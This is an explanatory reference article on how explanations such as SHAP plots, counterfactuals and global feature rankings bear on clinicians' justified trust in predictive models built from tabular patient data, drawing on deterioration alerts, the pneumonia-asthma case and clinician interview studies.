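# Explanations as Grounds for Trusting Clinical AI on Tabular Patient Data

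## What would it mean to trust a clinical model because of its explanation?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. Most US hospitals now run predictive software inside the electronic health record, and one of its most common uses is to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. Some of these tools add an explanation, a simplified account of how the patient's data led to the output, so that staff can judge whether to believe the output.

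Suppose a nurse on a general ward opens the chart of a patient admitted the day before. A banner marks the patient as likely to deteriorate within 24 hours, which here means dying or moving to intensive care. Below it are three contributing features: high oxygen delivery, fast breathing, and fast heart rate. The nurse can call a doctor, look in on the patient, or carry on with the round. What is the nurse justified in believing on the basis of that list?

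*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient at risk, the alert showed a warning and the model's top reasons for it. The nurse could reply that there was no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would tell a doctor immediately.

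Even without the list, an alert can give a nurse grounds to believe that a patient is at risk. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a ward model that US regulators have cleared for use. Deterioration within 24 hours followed 14.2% of the scores above the model's high-risk threshold, so a nurse who knows only that such an alert has fired can put the risk at about one in seven. That is high for a ward, since at most about 5% of hospitalized patients deteriorate at any point in their stay, but most alerts are still not followed by deterioration within a day.

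The list could add several things to this. It could confirm that the chart holds those three values, which the nurse can already see. It could show that the values raised the model's output, which is a fact about the software. It could suggest that the patient's trouble is in the lungs, a claim about the patient that needs medical knowledge to back it. Or it could give a reason to think that this alert is the one in seven. From here on, "explanation-based evidence" means an explanation used as a reason to believe the prediction or to trust the model behind it.

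Under US law, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device can depend on something like an explanation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, sets out four criteria that decision support software must meet to be exempt. One is that the software must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it. This criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, not whether professionals who review the basis make good decisions.

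### Models, tables and kinds of explanation

The model in the scene uses tabular clinical data, which is patient data arranged in rows and columns. eCARTv5 uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, time of day, nurses' notes on the patient's condition, and recent trends. Such a table is partly a record of what staff did. Clinicians tend to order a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate poor circulation) only when a patient already worries them, so Churpek and colleagues kept using a lactate value for 24 hours and then treated it as missing. An entry that looks purely physiological may therefore also reflect a colleague's suspicion.

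A glass-box model is simple enough for a user to trace how it reaches each prediction. The Modified Early Warning Score, an older ward tool that a nurse can work out by hand, is a fair example. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) defines a black box as a model too complex for the user to trace its predictions. eCARTv5 fits this definition because it combines a large number of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and nobody at a bedside can trace a prediction through them.

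Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how features relate to a model's output across a whole dataset, while a local explanation describes why the model gave its output for one patient. A ranking that puts breathing rate first across a million admissions is global, and it doesn't show whether breathing rate contributed much to the alert on this nurse's screen. A glass-box model offers both kinds, as Röber and colleagues point out, while a black box typically gets only local explanations, from a separate procedure run on the finished model.

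Local explanations come in three common types. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, illustrate each with a deterioration model that reads 55 features over time, and their example can stand in for the patient in the scene:

- An attribution explanation scores each input by how much it moved the prediction up or down, and here the oxygen delivered about 26 hours after admission gets a large positive score.
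- A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the patient's values that would change the output: with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less delivered oxygen and higher blood pressure, this patient would fall out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule-based explanation gives conditions that are enough for the prediction: with lactate above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21% (the level in ordinary air), breathing above 20 a minute and heart rate above 92, other changes are unlikely to take this patient out of the top 5%.

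None of these is treatment advice, though the counterfactual can easily be mistaken for it. A drug that slows the heart would move one of the model's inputs in the direction the counterfactual indicates, and might even turn off the alert, without treating the infection that made the heart race.

### Two pictures in the clinician's head

That confusion is possible because the nurse is keeping two mental models at once, where a mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves. One is of the patient and covers what is wrong, what is likely to happen next, and what would help. The other is of the AI and covers which data it uses, what it tends to miss, and how often it gives false alarms.

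The same three features can change the nurse's understanding of either the patient or the model. Suppose the nurse had not noticed the breathing rate creeping up, and the list prompts a second look. The nurse then understands the patient better but may know no more about the model. If the patient has instead used oxygen at home for years, the nurse might see "high oxygen delivery" on the list and conclude that the model may be treating this patient's normal state as a new problem. The nurse then understands the model better, and the right response may be to discount the alert.

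Researchers can measure a clinician's picture of the patient separately from their picture of the AI. Brown and colleagues asked clinicians to pick the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, showed them an explanation, and let them change the ranking, which tracks their picture of the patient. They also asked whether the explanation had increased the clinician's understanding of how the model makes predictions. This concerns the picture of the AI, or at least the clinician's confidence in it, since the answer is a self-report. Interfaces can inform both pictures too. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers on clinical interfaces, lists both the patient's own data and facts about the model, such as what data it was trained on, among the things designers display.

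A study can therefore find that an explanation "helped understanding" without making clear what the clinician now understands. To support trust in the model, the explanation has to improve the clinician's understanding of the model itself. A list that only reminds the clinician to check the patient's breathing may be well worth having, but a plain table of abnormal values might work equally well.

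### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Research on explainable AI uses the word "trust" inconsistently. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) starts from a standard definition by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of doing what the system advises. The paper contrasts two experiments outside medicine that both set out to study trust. In one, researchers counted how often people accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was fake. In the other, they gave people a survey scale about a university admissions algorithm. The first measured reliance and the second measured trust, so a finding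 about either doesn't carry over to the other.

A nurse's response to an alert doesn't always show whether the nurse trusts it. A nurse can think the alert is rubbish and still call the doctor because hospital policy requires it, or trust the alert and be too busy to act.

Where the advice is a number, one measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

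$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a nurse first estimates the risk at 10%, sees a model estimate of 50% and revises to 20%, the nurse has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, which is a weight of 0.25. The formula doesn't measure whether moving was a good idea.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. How often a clinician agrees with the model doesn't show whether their reliance is appropriate. At eCARTv5's hit rate, about 14 of every 100 alerts are for patients in trouble. A nurse who can't tell which alerts are correct might summon the intensive care team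 for all 100, needlessly in about 86 cases, or dismiss them all, which would be right in those 86 cases but miss the 14 patients in trouble.

If an alert means a "one in seven" risk and the patient stays well, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake. That risk is ample reason to go to the bedside but a poor reason to move someone to intensive care, so what counts as following the alert depends on the action. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021) took this into account when planning a hospital alert in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. Its banner gives a "1 in 5 chance" of an emergency call or transfer to intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours, and the clinician's first step is to assess the patient and judge whether the alert holds up. In what follows, a "wrong" alert is one for a patient who would not have deteriorated even if nobody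 had responded to it. Hospital records can't always identify these alerts, because prompt treatment sometimes prevents the event the model predicted.

### Five conditions for justified trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which belongs to the user, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system. It calls trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and tests for this by asking whether the trust would change if the model worked better or worse. Suppose the hospital swapped in a much worse model overnight but kept the same polished screen. If the nurse would trust the new model just as much, that trust would be unwarranted, because it would come from the screen rather than from how well the model works.

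Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. One is evaluation, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The other is reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. Trusting a model because of its explanation is trust of the second kind. For this kind, they require that the user understand how the model actually reasons, and that its reasoning match the user's prior idea of sound reasoning.

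That is a good start, but it seems too weak for the ward. Any nurse would expect to see fast breathing, a fast heart rate and extra oxygen listed for a patient who looks unwell, and many such patients never deteriorate. The nurse could understand the model perfectly and agree with every item on the list as readily on all six false alarms as on the true one. The five conditions below draw on the work above, but they are this reference's own way of organizing the question, not an established standard.

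1. The explanation is faithful to the model. The three features on the screen really did drive the output. If the time of day did most of the work, the list describes some other model. Any short list leaves things out, too: Brown and colleagues displayed between five and seven features per attribution explanation, out of 55, and what matters is whether the omissions change the story.

2. The clinician reads it correctly. In the example from Brown and colleagues, delivered oxygen has a score of 4.5. This means that it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average for other features and times. It does not mean 4.5 percentage points of risk, or a risk 4.5 times as high, and a busy reader could be forgiven for either guess.

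3. The clinician can check it against something known. The easy case is a bad input. If "high oxygen delivery" is on the list and the patient is sitting up breathing room air, the nurse has caught an error that the bare alert would have hidden. Checking the weights is harder. Few people know how much a heart rate of 95 ought to add to a 24-hour risk, and without some such prior, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, even a very simple model gives the user no basis for trust in its reasoning.

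4. The explanation looks different when the prediction is wrong. This is the condition that makes it evidence about the prediction. At a hit rate of 14.2%, the odds that an alert is true are 0.142 to 0.858. If a given list appears equally often with true and false alarms, seeing it leaves those odds where they were. If it appears twice as often with true ones, the odds double and the probability rises to about 25%. How sensible the list looks doesn't enter into the sum.

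5. Seeing it improves reliance. Clinicians who get the prediction with its explanation should follow right predictions more often, or wrong ones less often, than clinicians who get the prediction alone, and without a larger loss on the other side. Suppose an explanation raises the rate of following from 60% to 75% for right and wrong alerts alike. It has made the model more persuasive, and the clinicians are no better at telling when to listen.

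Better reliance on a model would not be enough to show that its explanations are grounds for trusting it. An explanation with invented contents might still improve decisions by making people slow down and look at the patient. That would be a good reason to keep showing it, but its contents would still not be grounds for trusting the model. Conversely, a faithful, readable and informative explanation might have no effect because staff on a night shift don't have time to read it.

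Most studies test only one or two of these conditions. Much of the technical literature doesn't involve users. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI in which almost 60% had no evaluation and 8% had a qualitative evaluation with domain experts. Experiments on reliance do involve users, but mostly novices. Raees and Papangelis searched all fields for experiments with an objective measure of appropriate, over- or under-reliance and ended up with 22, of which 20 used novices.

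Even careful clinical studies tend to leave out cases where the model is wrong. Brown and colleagues recruited practising nurses and physicians and generated their explanations from a working model, which is more than many studies do. But all five of their patient cases were high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they would look that way to a clinician. Participants rated their own trust and understanding but never had to identify an alert they should reject.

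## Why do studies of tabular clinical data mostly report global feature relationships?

Most clinical prediction models are never tested in a study where nurses or doctors respond to their alerts. Their explanation is a figure in the paper that introduces the model, and it often describes a whole dataset, for example by ranking the inputs or plotting predicted risk against age or blood pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis. Sixty-four reported some kind of explanation, but only three evaluated a model prospectively, on new patients as they came in.

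The reasons are mostly practical. A global figure is easy to produce and fits on a page, and researchers who have no clinician to consult can compare it with a textbook. Global figures also help researchers spot strange patterns that a model has learned from its data. They are a much weaker reason to believe a particular prediction, though some papers use them that way.

### How the usual displays work

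*The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviews 76 papers that explained black-box models of tabular health records. Of these, 63 used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features, and 11 used other feature-importance scores. Partial dependence plots appeared in 15 papers according to the review's table, but 11 according to its abstract.

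**Permutation importance** measures how much a trained model's accuracy depends on a feature. It compares the model's error on patients with known outcomes before and after one column, such as breathing rate, is shuffled. Each patient gets another patient's breathing rate, while the rest of the row stays the same.

$$\text{importance of feature } j = \text{error with column } j \text{ shuffled} - \text{error with the original data}$$

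According to Caterson and colleagues, the early version of this method retrained the model after each shuffle. The standard procedure doesn't, so it needs little compute. A small increase in error can mean that the model ignores the feature, or that another column contains the same information. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise when the kidneys fail, so shuffling either one may increase the error only slightly, and both can look unimportant in a model that depends heavily on kidney function. The score also doesn't show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk.

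**Partial dependence** shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. Pick a value $x$ for the feature, write it into every patient's row, leave the other columns alone, run the model on all the altered rows, and average the results:

$$PD(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,\ \text{other features of patient } i)$$

Suppose the dataset has three patients. If we set everyone's breathing rate to 16, the model predicts risks of 4%, 8% and 30%, so the curve's value at 16 is their average, 14%. If we set it to 30, the predictions become 10%, 20% and 45%, and the curve rises to 25%. Repeating this for other breathing rates traces the whole curve.

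Some of the altered rows may describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as someone two metres tall who weighs 40 kg. The average can also hide differences between patients. If a feature raises the risk for half of them and lowers it equally for the other half, the curve is flat. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing one line per patient, but only three of the 76 papers used them.

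**A SHAP summary plot** starts from individual patients. For each one, SHAP takes the gap between that patient's prediction and the average prediction and splits it among the features, so every feature gets a positive or negative number and the numbers add up to the gap. The summary plot pools these numbers. In the bar version, the length of a feature's bar is the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring their sign:

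$$\text{importance of feature } j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for patient $i$. In the "beeswarm" version, each feature has a row and each patient is a dot in it. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's own measurement was high or low. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, made both versions for a model of death in intensive care among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Urine output over the first 24 hours comes top, with low output pushing the predicted risk up.

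The plot shows which features move the model's output most across these patients. Unlike permutation importance, the calculation doesn't use the true outcomes, so a badly wrong model can have as tidy a plot as an accurate one. Averaging also pushes rare conditions down the ranking. In a simple additive model, a condition that adds 20 percentage points of risk but affects one patient in 100 gets an average of about 0.4 points, so it would rank below a feature that moves every prediction by one point.

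Experts disagree about whether to pool SHAP values across patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction*, a review, lists pooling as a strength of the method. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, reserves SHAP for single patients and warns against using it to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk. The warning seems right for readers who want to know how risk changes with a lab value, and partial dependence shows that more directly. The pooled plot is defensible as a ranking of the variables the model uses.

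**Shape functions** belong to generalized additive models, which are glass-box models. For a risk prediction, such a model adds up one contribution per feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the predicted risk, $b$ is a constant, and each $s$ is a shape function, a curve giving the amount the model adds for each value of one feature. One modern fitting algorithm starts with every curve flat. It fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining error using only one feature, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It repeats this for each feature in turn, cycling through all of them many times.

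These curves are the model itself, whereas a partial dependence curve summarises a model from outside. To make a prediction, the model reads the patient's value off each curve, adds the results to a constant and converts the total to a probability. The same curves therefore give both global and local explanations, and both are exact. The drawback is that, in the plain version, a heart rate of 110 contributes the same amount whatever else is wrong with the patient.

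### The asthma case

The classic argument for looking at such curves comes from a 1990s US research project that trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records had found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

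Doctors consider asthma a serious added danger in pneumonia, so hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. The pattern in the data was real, but acting on it could have killed people, because the model would have suggested sending these patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The team decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could inspect it for others like it.

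Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted additive models to pneumonia data, and the asthma effect was visible as a term that lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete or redraw that term by hand. Caterson and colleagues say that additive models have a reputation for predicting less well than black boxes, but on the pneumonia data they did about as well as a random forest, a standard black-box method.

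Some global displays could easily have failed to show the problem. A bar chart of permutation importance or average SHAP values would not have shown whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk, and asthma's bar might have been short. A beeswarm plot would have shown the direction if asthma had ranked among the top 20 features. A partial dependence plot of asthma would have revealed the problem in the neural network, if someone had thought to make one.

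The curve also couldn't show why asthma patients did well. Explaining that required people who knew how hospitals handled them. A reader without that knowledge might have mistaken the curve for a medical discovery.

A global display looks the same for every patient, so on its own it can't help a clinician tell a true alert from a false one. It can give a reason to trust or distrust the model as a whole, or its predictions for a recognisable group. For example, a doctor who had seen the asthma curve would have had good reason to ignore a "low risk" label on anyone with asthma.

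### Why modelling papers stop at the global figure

Nguyen and Mittal developed their models on 20,058 patients, and no journal will print a separate explanation for each one, but two panels covering the top 20 features fit on half a page. Researchers are also often more interested in the population than in individual patients. Caterson and colleagues found that most of the 76 papers emphasized using explanation methods to reason about causes, especially for COVID-19, when doctors still knew little about the disease. An explanation for one patient is of little use to researchers looking for risk factors, though the asthma case shows why inferring causes from these plots is risky.

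Tabular data is also easy to pool across patients, because each column means the same thing in every row. The heart rate column always records heart rate, whereas the top left pixel of an X-ray need not show the same thing in each patient. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) repeats the now-standard advice that global methods suit structured data and local methods suit images and text, where they can pick out the pixels or words behind a prediction.

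Researchers can also check a global ranking against known risk factors without consulting anyone. *Explainability in action*, a comparison of explanation methods on healthcare tables, does this with pooled SHAP values and shape functions. It calls the exercise a "qualitative alignment check", states that no clinician reviewed the results, and claims no clinical validity for them. A local explanation is harder to check this way because cardiology textbooks list high blood pressure as a risk factor but don't give the share of a particular patient's risk that it accounts for.

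Reviews of the wider literature suggest that explanation methods are usually evaluated without users. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each introducing a new explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Only 22% ran a user study, and 23% of those used domain experts, or about one paper in 20 overall. Among the papers that measured explanation quality with numbers, coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe about the subject, was one of the two properties tested most often.

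*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024) reviews 512 journal articles that applied existing methods between 2021 and early 2024. The previous section cited this review for its high share of unevaluated explanations, and a further 20% of the articles relied on anecdotal evidence. Both reviews cover every field and type of data, so the figures for clinical tables could differ, but the available medical evidence is consistent with them. *Clinical XAI* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2026) reviewed 97 clinical studies and found that only a minority reported any validation involving clinicians. A scoping review by Dusseljee-Peute and co-authors searched three databases for work that involved future users in designing explainable decision support for hospitals and found 11 studies.

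The use of retrospective data is probably another reason studies mostly report global relationships, though this is inferred from what the datasets lack, and researchers don't report it as a motive. Nguyen and Mittal used de-identified records of past admissions. They note that the records don't fully capture frailty, how well the patient functioned before intensive care, or decisions to limit treatment. A clinician would want all three before judging an explanation of one patient's risk, but averages over thousands of patients are easier to discuss without them.

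Clinicians have also spent more time on explanations for medical imaging than for tabular data. Röber and colleagues say imaging is probably the field where explanation methods are used most, judging by the number of publications, and that tabular data have seen fewer applications and fewer user tests.

A last reason is that clinicians themselves ask for global information, but they ask for facts that a SHAP plot doesn't show. Röber and colleagues cite an imaging study in which pathologists wanted to know what data a tool had learned from and how cautious its decisions were, and another medical study in which practitioners asked how recent the model was. A bar chart that ranks urine output as the top feature doesn't show whether the training data included patients like the clinician's own.

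### Rankings as grounds for trust

Several recent papers go further and present the ranking as a reason for clinicians to trust the model. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained models to detect a thickened heart muscle from tables of measurements taken from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their best model separated cases from normal recordings with an area under the curve of 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They write that global rankings let clinicians verify that the model's logic fits medical knowledge, "building trust in the system". They leave it to future work to test how explanations affect clinicians.

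The features at the top of their rankings match what cardiologists look for. But the diagnoses in the training data came from cardiologists reading the same ECGs, not from heart scans, so a model that learns to imitate those readings should end up using the same signs. The match therefore supports the claim that the model has learned to read ECGs conventionally, but gives little support to the claim that a flagged patient has a thickened heart. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the first claim can be true when the second is false.

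Nguyen and Mittal claim more modestly that their SHAP rankings support the models' "face validity", and they admit that they didn't test how clinicians understand or use the output. Their paper provides a good test of face validity because it ranks features for two models of very different quality. The model of death did moderately well on an older set of patients, with an area under the curve of 0.743. The model of length of stay explained under 4% of the variation in that set, and its predictions missed by 89 hours on average. Yet its ranking looks just as sensible: high temperature, early use of a drug that raises blood pressure, old age, low urine output and low oxygen. Nguyen and Mittal call the picture "coherent and clinically intuitive", but a doctor shown only the two rankings couldn't tell which model was nearly useless.

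That is awkward for a one-line claim in *Proposed Comprehensive Methodology Integrated with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on detecting breast cancer from blood chemistry: clinicians can rely on a forecast when the model's explanation agrees with their own thinking. The claim concerns explanations for single patients, but checking those for agreement leaves the same gap. Agreement shows that the model uses sensible inputs, but only a comparison with outcomes can show how well it uses them.

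The modelling papers that do consult clinicians tend to collect ratings from a handful of them. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians from one institution score its SHAP explanations on seven items. The average scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, and the paper rightly treats them only as a source of hypotheses.

The most direct evidence that clinicians like global displays comes from a pilot with ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians, reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Each physician saw three anonymised patient cases with four kinds of explanation from a heart disease model in a 30-minute session, and rated usefulness from 1 to 5.

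| Explanation | Scope | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP global plot | Whole dataset | 4.5 |
| Counterfactual statement | One patient | 4.2 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient's prediction | One patient | 3.1 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | One patient | Not reported |

The missing result for the waterfall plot matters most here. A waterfall plot shows SHAP values for a single patient, so comparing it with the global SHAP plot would have kept the method fixed and changed only the scope. Without that comparison, the global plot may have done better because physicians want population-level information, or because a sorted chart is easier to read than LIME's output, which participants found too technical. They praised the global plot for "immediately showing what matters most", but the features that matter most across a dataset may not matter much for the patient in the case.

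Physicians in the pilot didn't have to make any decisions or spot wrong predictions, so a high rating means that they found the plot useful to look at. Physicians can find an explanation useful and still misunderstand the model. One said of the counterfactuals, "I can tell the patient what to change," mistaking a counterfactual for treatment advice.

### What user studies show clinicians

Across explainable AI as a whole, local explanations are more common than global ones. Saarela and Podgorelec found that 53% of the 512 articles they reviewed used only local explanations and another 29% combined local with global, leaving fewer than one in five with only global explanations. Nauta and colleagues likewise found that most new methods explain single predictions. Both samples include a lot of work on images and text, where local methods dominate.

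It is plausible that studies of tabular clinical data mostly report global feature relationships, but no firm count supports this. Nguyen and Mittal rest their interpretation mainly on global rankings, as do Zhou and colleagues, but two papers are only examples. Caterson and colleagues counted the methods used, but SHAP can produce both global and per-patient displays, so their count doesn't show which kind each paper reported. Some modelling papers report both. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* attributes each patient's prediction to the inputs and also pools the results. In some fields, most papers use no explicit explanation method. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review, found one in only 16 of 169 studies.

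Local explanations are common in user studies, which are a separate literature. Brown and colleagues, whose deterioration model supplied the examples in the previous section, showed nurses and physicians attributions, counterfactuals and rules for particular patients. Three of the four displays in the ten-physician pilot were also local. This makes sense, since a participant who has to judge a patient needs a display about that patient. However, few user studies can show whether local or global explanations work better, because most use only one explanation method. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 55 of the studies used a single method and 23 used several.

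One experiment that did compare the two used members of the public, so it is weak evidence about clinicians. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, gave 50 people local and global explanations of a heart disease prediction, and most preferred the global ones. But the "global" version listed all the model's rules for high risk and then identified the one that applied to the patient, so it included a local explanation. People may well have liked seeing the patient's rule next to the others, which neither a ranking of features across the population nor a list of three features would show them.

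Global and local displays both miss context that is not in the table. In the case of the patient who has used oxygen at home for years, a global plot might show that delivered oxygen is a strong predictor on average, and a local plot might show that it raised this patient's score. If the table has no column for home oxygen, neither plot can show that the value is normal for this patient. Where the relevant column does exist, some displays can show part of the context. Zhou and colleagues, for example, plot each leading feature's SHAP values against its measurements and colour the dots by a second, interacting feature. But if a team has agreed with a frail patient's family not to escalate treatment, and nobody has recorded this in a form the model can use, any explanation of that patient's risk of death can only attribute it to urine output, oxygen level and other features in the table.

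## How does a clinician's reasoning differ from a list of important features?

A local feature list explains a model's output for one patient, while a clinician looking at the same patient is trying to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Both involve the heart rate and lab results, but in such different ways that a list can be entirely correct about the model and still leave out most of what the clinician needs to judge the alert.

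### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

In the 1970s, researchers began watching doctors question people trained to play patients, and asked the doctors to think aloud. The doctors thought of one or a few possible diagnoses early on, then looked for information that would confirm or refute them, rather than collecting all the facts before drawing a conclusion (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*).

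This is called hypothetico-deductive reasoning, and the researchers had hoped it was what made doctors expert at diagnosis, so that they could teach it. But medical students reasoned the same way, only with worse hypotheses. Doing well on one case also didn't predict doing well on another, even within a specialty. Expertise seemed to depend mostly on what a doctor knew about particular diseases.

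According to one influential account, doctors store that knowledge as illness scripts. An illness script is a remembered pattern of a disease that links the conditions in which it tends to arise, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting signs and symptoms. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, give the example of a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and says that the headache started slowly. Her doctor immediately thinks of migraine and expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If a few questions confirm this, the doctor can assume that other typical features are present. But if she has a fever, the doctor also has to consider a brain abscess and starts looking for findings that would distinguish it from migraine.

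The fever matters because migraine doesn't explain it. A feature list might also rank fever first, but only because fever raised the score for the single outcome the model predicts. The list contains no competing diagnoses that the fever could help distinguish. It also ranks only what is already in the patient's row, whereas a doctor chooses what to find out next. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History*, a guide for student clinicians, describes this kind of reasoning as a way of working with information that unfolds over time.

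Script theory may not fully explain how doctors diagnose. Schmidt and Mamede report some support for other accounts, in which doctors remember typical cases or particular past patients, and they think several of these probably coexist. But in all of these accounts, including script theory, doctors associate a disease with a set of findings and check whether the patient has them.

### One set of results, three patients

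Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, built a small model that makes the comparison easy. It predicts decompensation, in which heart failure worsens and fluid builds up in the body. Its only inputs are seven blood results: NT-proBNP (a substance the heart releases under strain), hemoglobin, lactate, potassium, creatinine, pH and sodium. It uses one set of results at a time, with no earlier values. The researchers trained it on 173 observations to produce examples for interviews, and they say it isn't fit for clinical use.

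Suppose a woman with known heart failure comes in for a check-up, and a model like this puts her risk at 80%. The explanation ranks an NT-proBNP of 3,600 first, then low hemoglobin, then raised creatinine, a sign that her kidneys are filtering less. Her cardiologist opens the chart. Here are three invented histories that could lie behind those results (a diuretic is a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid):

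| Earlier results and treatment | How she is today | Likely reading | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP was 900 a month ago, and her treatment hasn't changed | Three kilos heavier, breathless when lying flat | Fluid is building up | Start or increase a diuretic |
| NT-proBNP has been about 3,500 for a year, with long-standing kidney disease | Weight steady, feels as usual | These are her normal values | Repeat the tests and keep watching |
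| NT-proBNP was 8,000 two weeks ago, when a doctor increased her diuretic | Five kilos lighter, dizzy on standing | The treatment has worked, perhaps too well | Consider reducing the diuretic |

The seven inputs are identical in all three cases, so the prediction and any faithful explanation of it are also identical. But the first patient needs more of a drug, while the third may need less of it.

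This is the difference between a single value and a trajectory, and a model could narrow it by including recent trends, as eCARTv5 does. But to pick out the third patient, the cardiologist also has to know that a doctor increased the diuretic and that some rise in creatinine can be an expected effect.

In interviews of about half an hour, Haas and colleagues showed 15 German professionals (twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) three explanations of one prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule. Some asked for the kind of information that separates the rows above. A nurse wanted normal ranges on the chart. Standard ranges would help with most patients, but not with the woman in the second row, whose usual NT-proBNP is far above normal. One cardiologist said that for several values the trajectory matters more than a single reading. Another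 said, "An 83% probability alone tells me little," and wanted to see the change from the patient's starting value.

Perhaps the most revealing result is that six of the 15 participants at first misread the counterfactual table. Each of its three rows was a hypothetical set of results, but these participants took the rows for one patient's results over time. This is an easy mistake because clinicians spend a lot of time reading tables of successive lab results.

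### Causes, chart entries and next steps

Low hemoglobin on the list could mean the patient is anaemic, which puts extra strain on the heart. It could also mean retained fluid has diluted her blood, in which case the low value is a result of the decompensation. The model can use hemoglobin equally well either way, since prediction only needs an association, but treatment depends on the cause.

The cardiologists in the German study disagreed about whether the counterfactuals could guide treatment. One thought they showed which treatments to pursue. Another warned that someone might respond to the table by giving a transfusion to raise the hemoglobin, "which wouldn't be the right step". If the patient is already overloaded with fluid, a transfusion adds more. The internist pointed out that nobody can treat NT-proBNP directly. These objections came from the participants' own knowledge of heart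 failure, which the table did not contain.

A model's feature can also lack context from the chart entry it came from, which usually has a date and an author, and often a reason. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found this problem with a mock-up of a tool for predicting when HIV treatment will stop controlling the virus. They asked 16 staff at a South Carolina clinic to think aloud while using it, then interviewed them. The timeline numbered the patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant couldn't tell how to read it. Another saw a reference to injection drug use in 2022 and wanted to know when someone had recorded it, because staff don't update such details at every visit.

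Homelessness, lack of money or insurance, and family support were missing entirely, though staff named them as predictors of whether treatment would work. A patient with no address, for instance, may have nowhere to receive medication.

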